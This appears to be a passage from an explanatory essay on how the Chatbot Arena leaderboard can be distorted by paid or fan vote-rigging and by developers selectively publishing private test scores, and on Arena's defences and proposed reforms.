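| Reject prompts that someone has used before | Adds about $2.20 per prompt to the cost | Does little to protect models that are easy to recognise |
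| Require a login and limit votes per account | Makes attackers pay for many accounts | People may use the site differently if they aren't anonymous |

Discarding surprising results could do a lot of harm. At the strictest setting, the site ignores every loss by a model with a predicted win rate above 70%. A model that wins 75% of its battles against weak opponents would then appear never to lose to them.

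The Google study estimated that attacking an undefended site would cost about $440. If attackers needed a new prompt every time, the 45,000 prompts that took Gemini from second to first would cost about $99,000. That would deter most fans and many bettors, but not a large company that thought first place was worth millions.

### Private tests and unequal access

Developers can also distort the ranking without anyone casting a dishonest vote. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Arena let companies test unreleased models privately and publish only the results they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

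Suppose all 27 versions are equally good, and luck typically moves each score about 5 points up or down. The highest of the 27 scores will then be about 10 points too high on average. In the earlier example, that would be enough to overtake a rival 5 points ahead.

Arena replied that any company could test several versions, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It estimated the benefit at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this would shrink to nothing as new votes arrived. This is plausible, because new votes would correct a score inflated by luck. If the versions differ in quality, choosing the best one is also a real improvement. But a company could still get publicity from a lucky score in the first days after a release, when public attention is highest.

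Singh and colleagues also found that companies had unequal access to Arena's data. They estimated that Google's models received 19.2% of the data from Arena's battles and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared 29.7%. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain in human votes.

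Arena also removed models unequally. Singh and colleagues found that it had retired 205 of 243 public models without notice, and most of those retired were open. Both sides have an interest in this dispute, because several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes in the ranking, and Arena sells services to companies it ranks.

Arena has since adopted some of the recommendations. It keeps a public list of retired models, and since September 2025 it has marked a privately tested model's score as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after release. But it hasn't adopted the proposals to publish every private score and to set a fixed limit on private versions, such as three at a time. The October 2026 rules still let developers test several versions and withdraw them.

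Better checks on voters wouldn't stop a company from publishing only the version with the luckiest score, and fans could still vote for their favourite even if every private score were published.

### Making honest votes worthwhile

Most of Arena's changes affecting voters make dishonest or careless votes harder to cast or less influential. In September 2025, it began removing votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. In January 2026, it applied its filters more consistently, including one for answers that reveal a model's identity. Since March 2026, only the person who wrote a prompt can vote on the videos generated from it.

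Arena also adjusts its scores for style. LMSYS (2024), the research group then running the site, added differences in length, headings, bold text and lists to the Bradley-Terry formula to remove their estimated effects from each model's score. This gives developers less reason to pad their models' answers for voters who choose the longer one without reading. However, it also discounts the votes of people who find headings useful. It doesn't stop deliberate manipulation either. In simulations by Min and colleagues, attackers still gained about four places on a ranking that corrected for length.

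In November 2025 Arena added a ranking based on the 5.5% of prompts it considers expert-level. Difficult prompts may show differences between models more clearly, but the voters are still ordinary visitors, not a panel of experts. Arena's rules and FAQ don't mention paying voters.

Arena could give visitors a reason to vote carefully by letting the winning model continue the conversation, as the original PRISM study did, instead of drawing two new models after each vote. This wouldn't deter bettors, so Arena would still need its defences.

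Zhao and colleagues suggest asking voters to explain their choices, which might make them think harder or skip the vote. But it would also make voting more of a chore, and an attacker could have a chatbot write the explanations.

A strategyproof voting rule wouldn't be enough, because such rules usually assume that each person votes once. Arena could instead hire a panel of raters whose identities it knows, pay them partly for their accuracy on golden questions, and compare their ranking with the public one. This would be expensive when two models are close. Distinguishing a 5-point lead from a tie would take about 19,000 direct comparisons of the two models, which would cost at least $19,000 at Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more each. The panel would also be judging answers to other people's questions, and might prefer different answers than the people who asked them.

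Another option is to rely less on votes. In June 2026 Arena launched a ranking of AI agents that uses signals such as whether people download the files an agent makes, ask it to try again or express disapproval. A person who needs a working spreadsheet has reason to download a good one and reject a bad one, so these signals may be more reliable than votes, which people can misreport without losing anything. But people also download files just to inspect them, and an attacker who knew which actions counted could fake those too.
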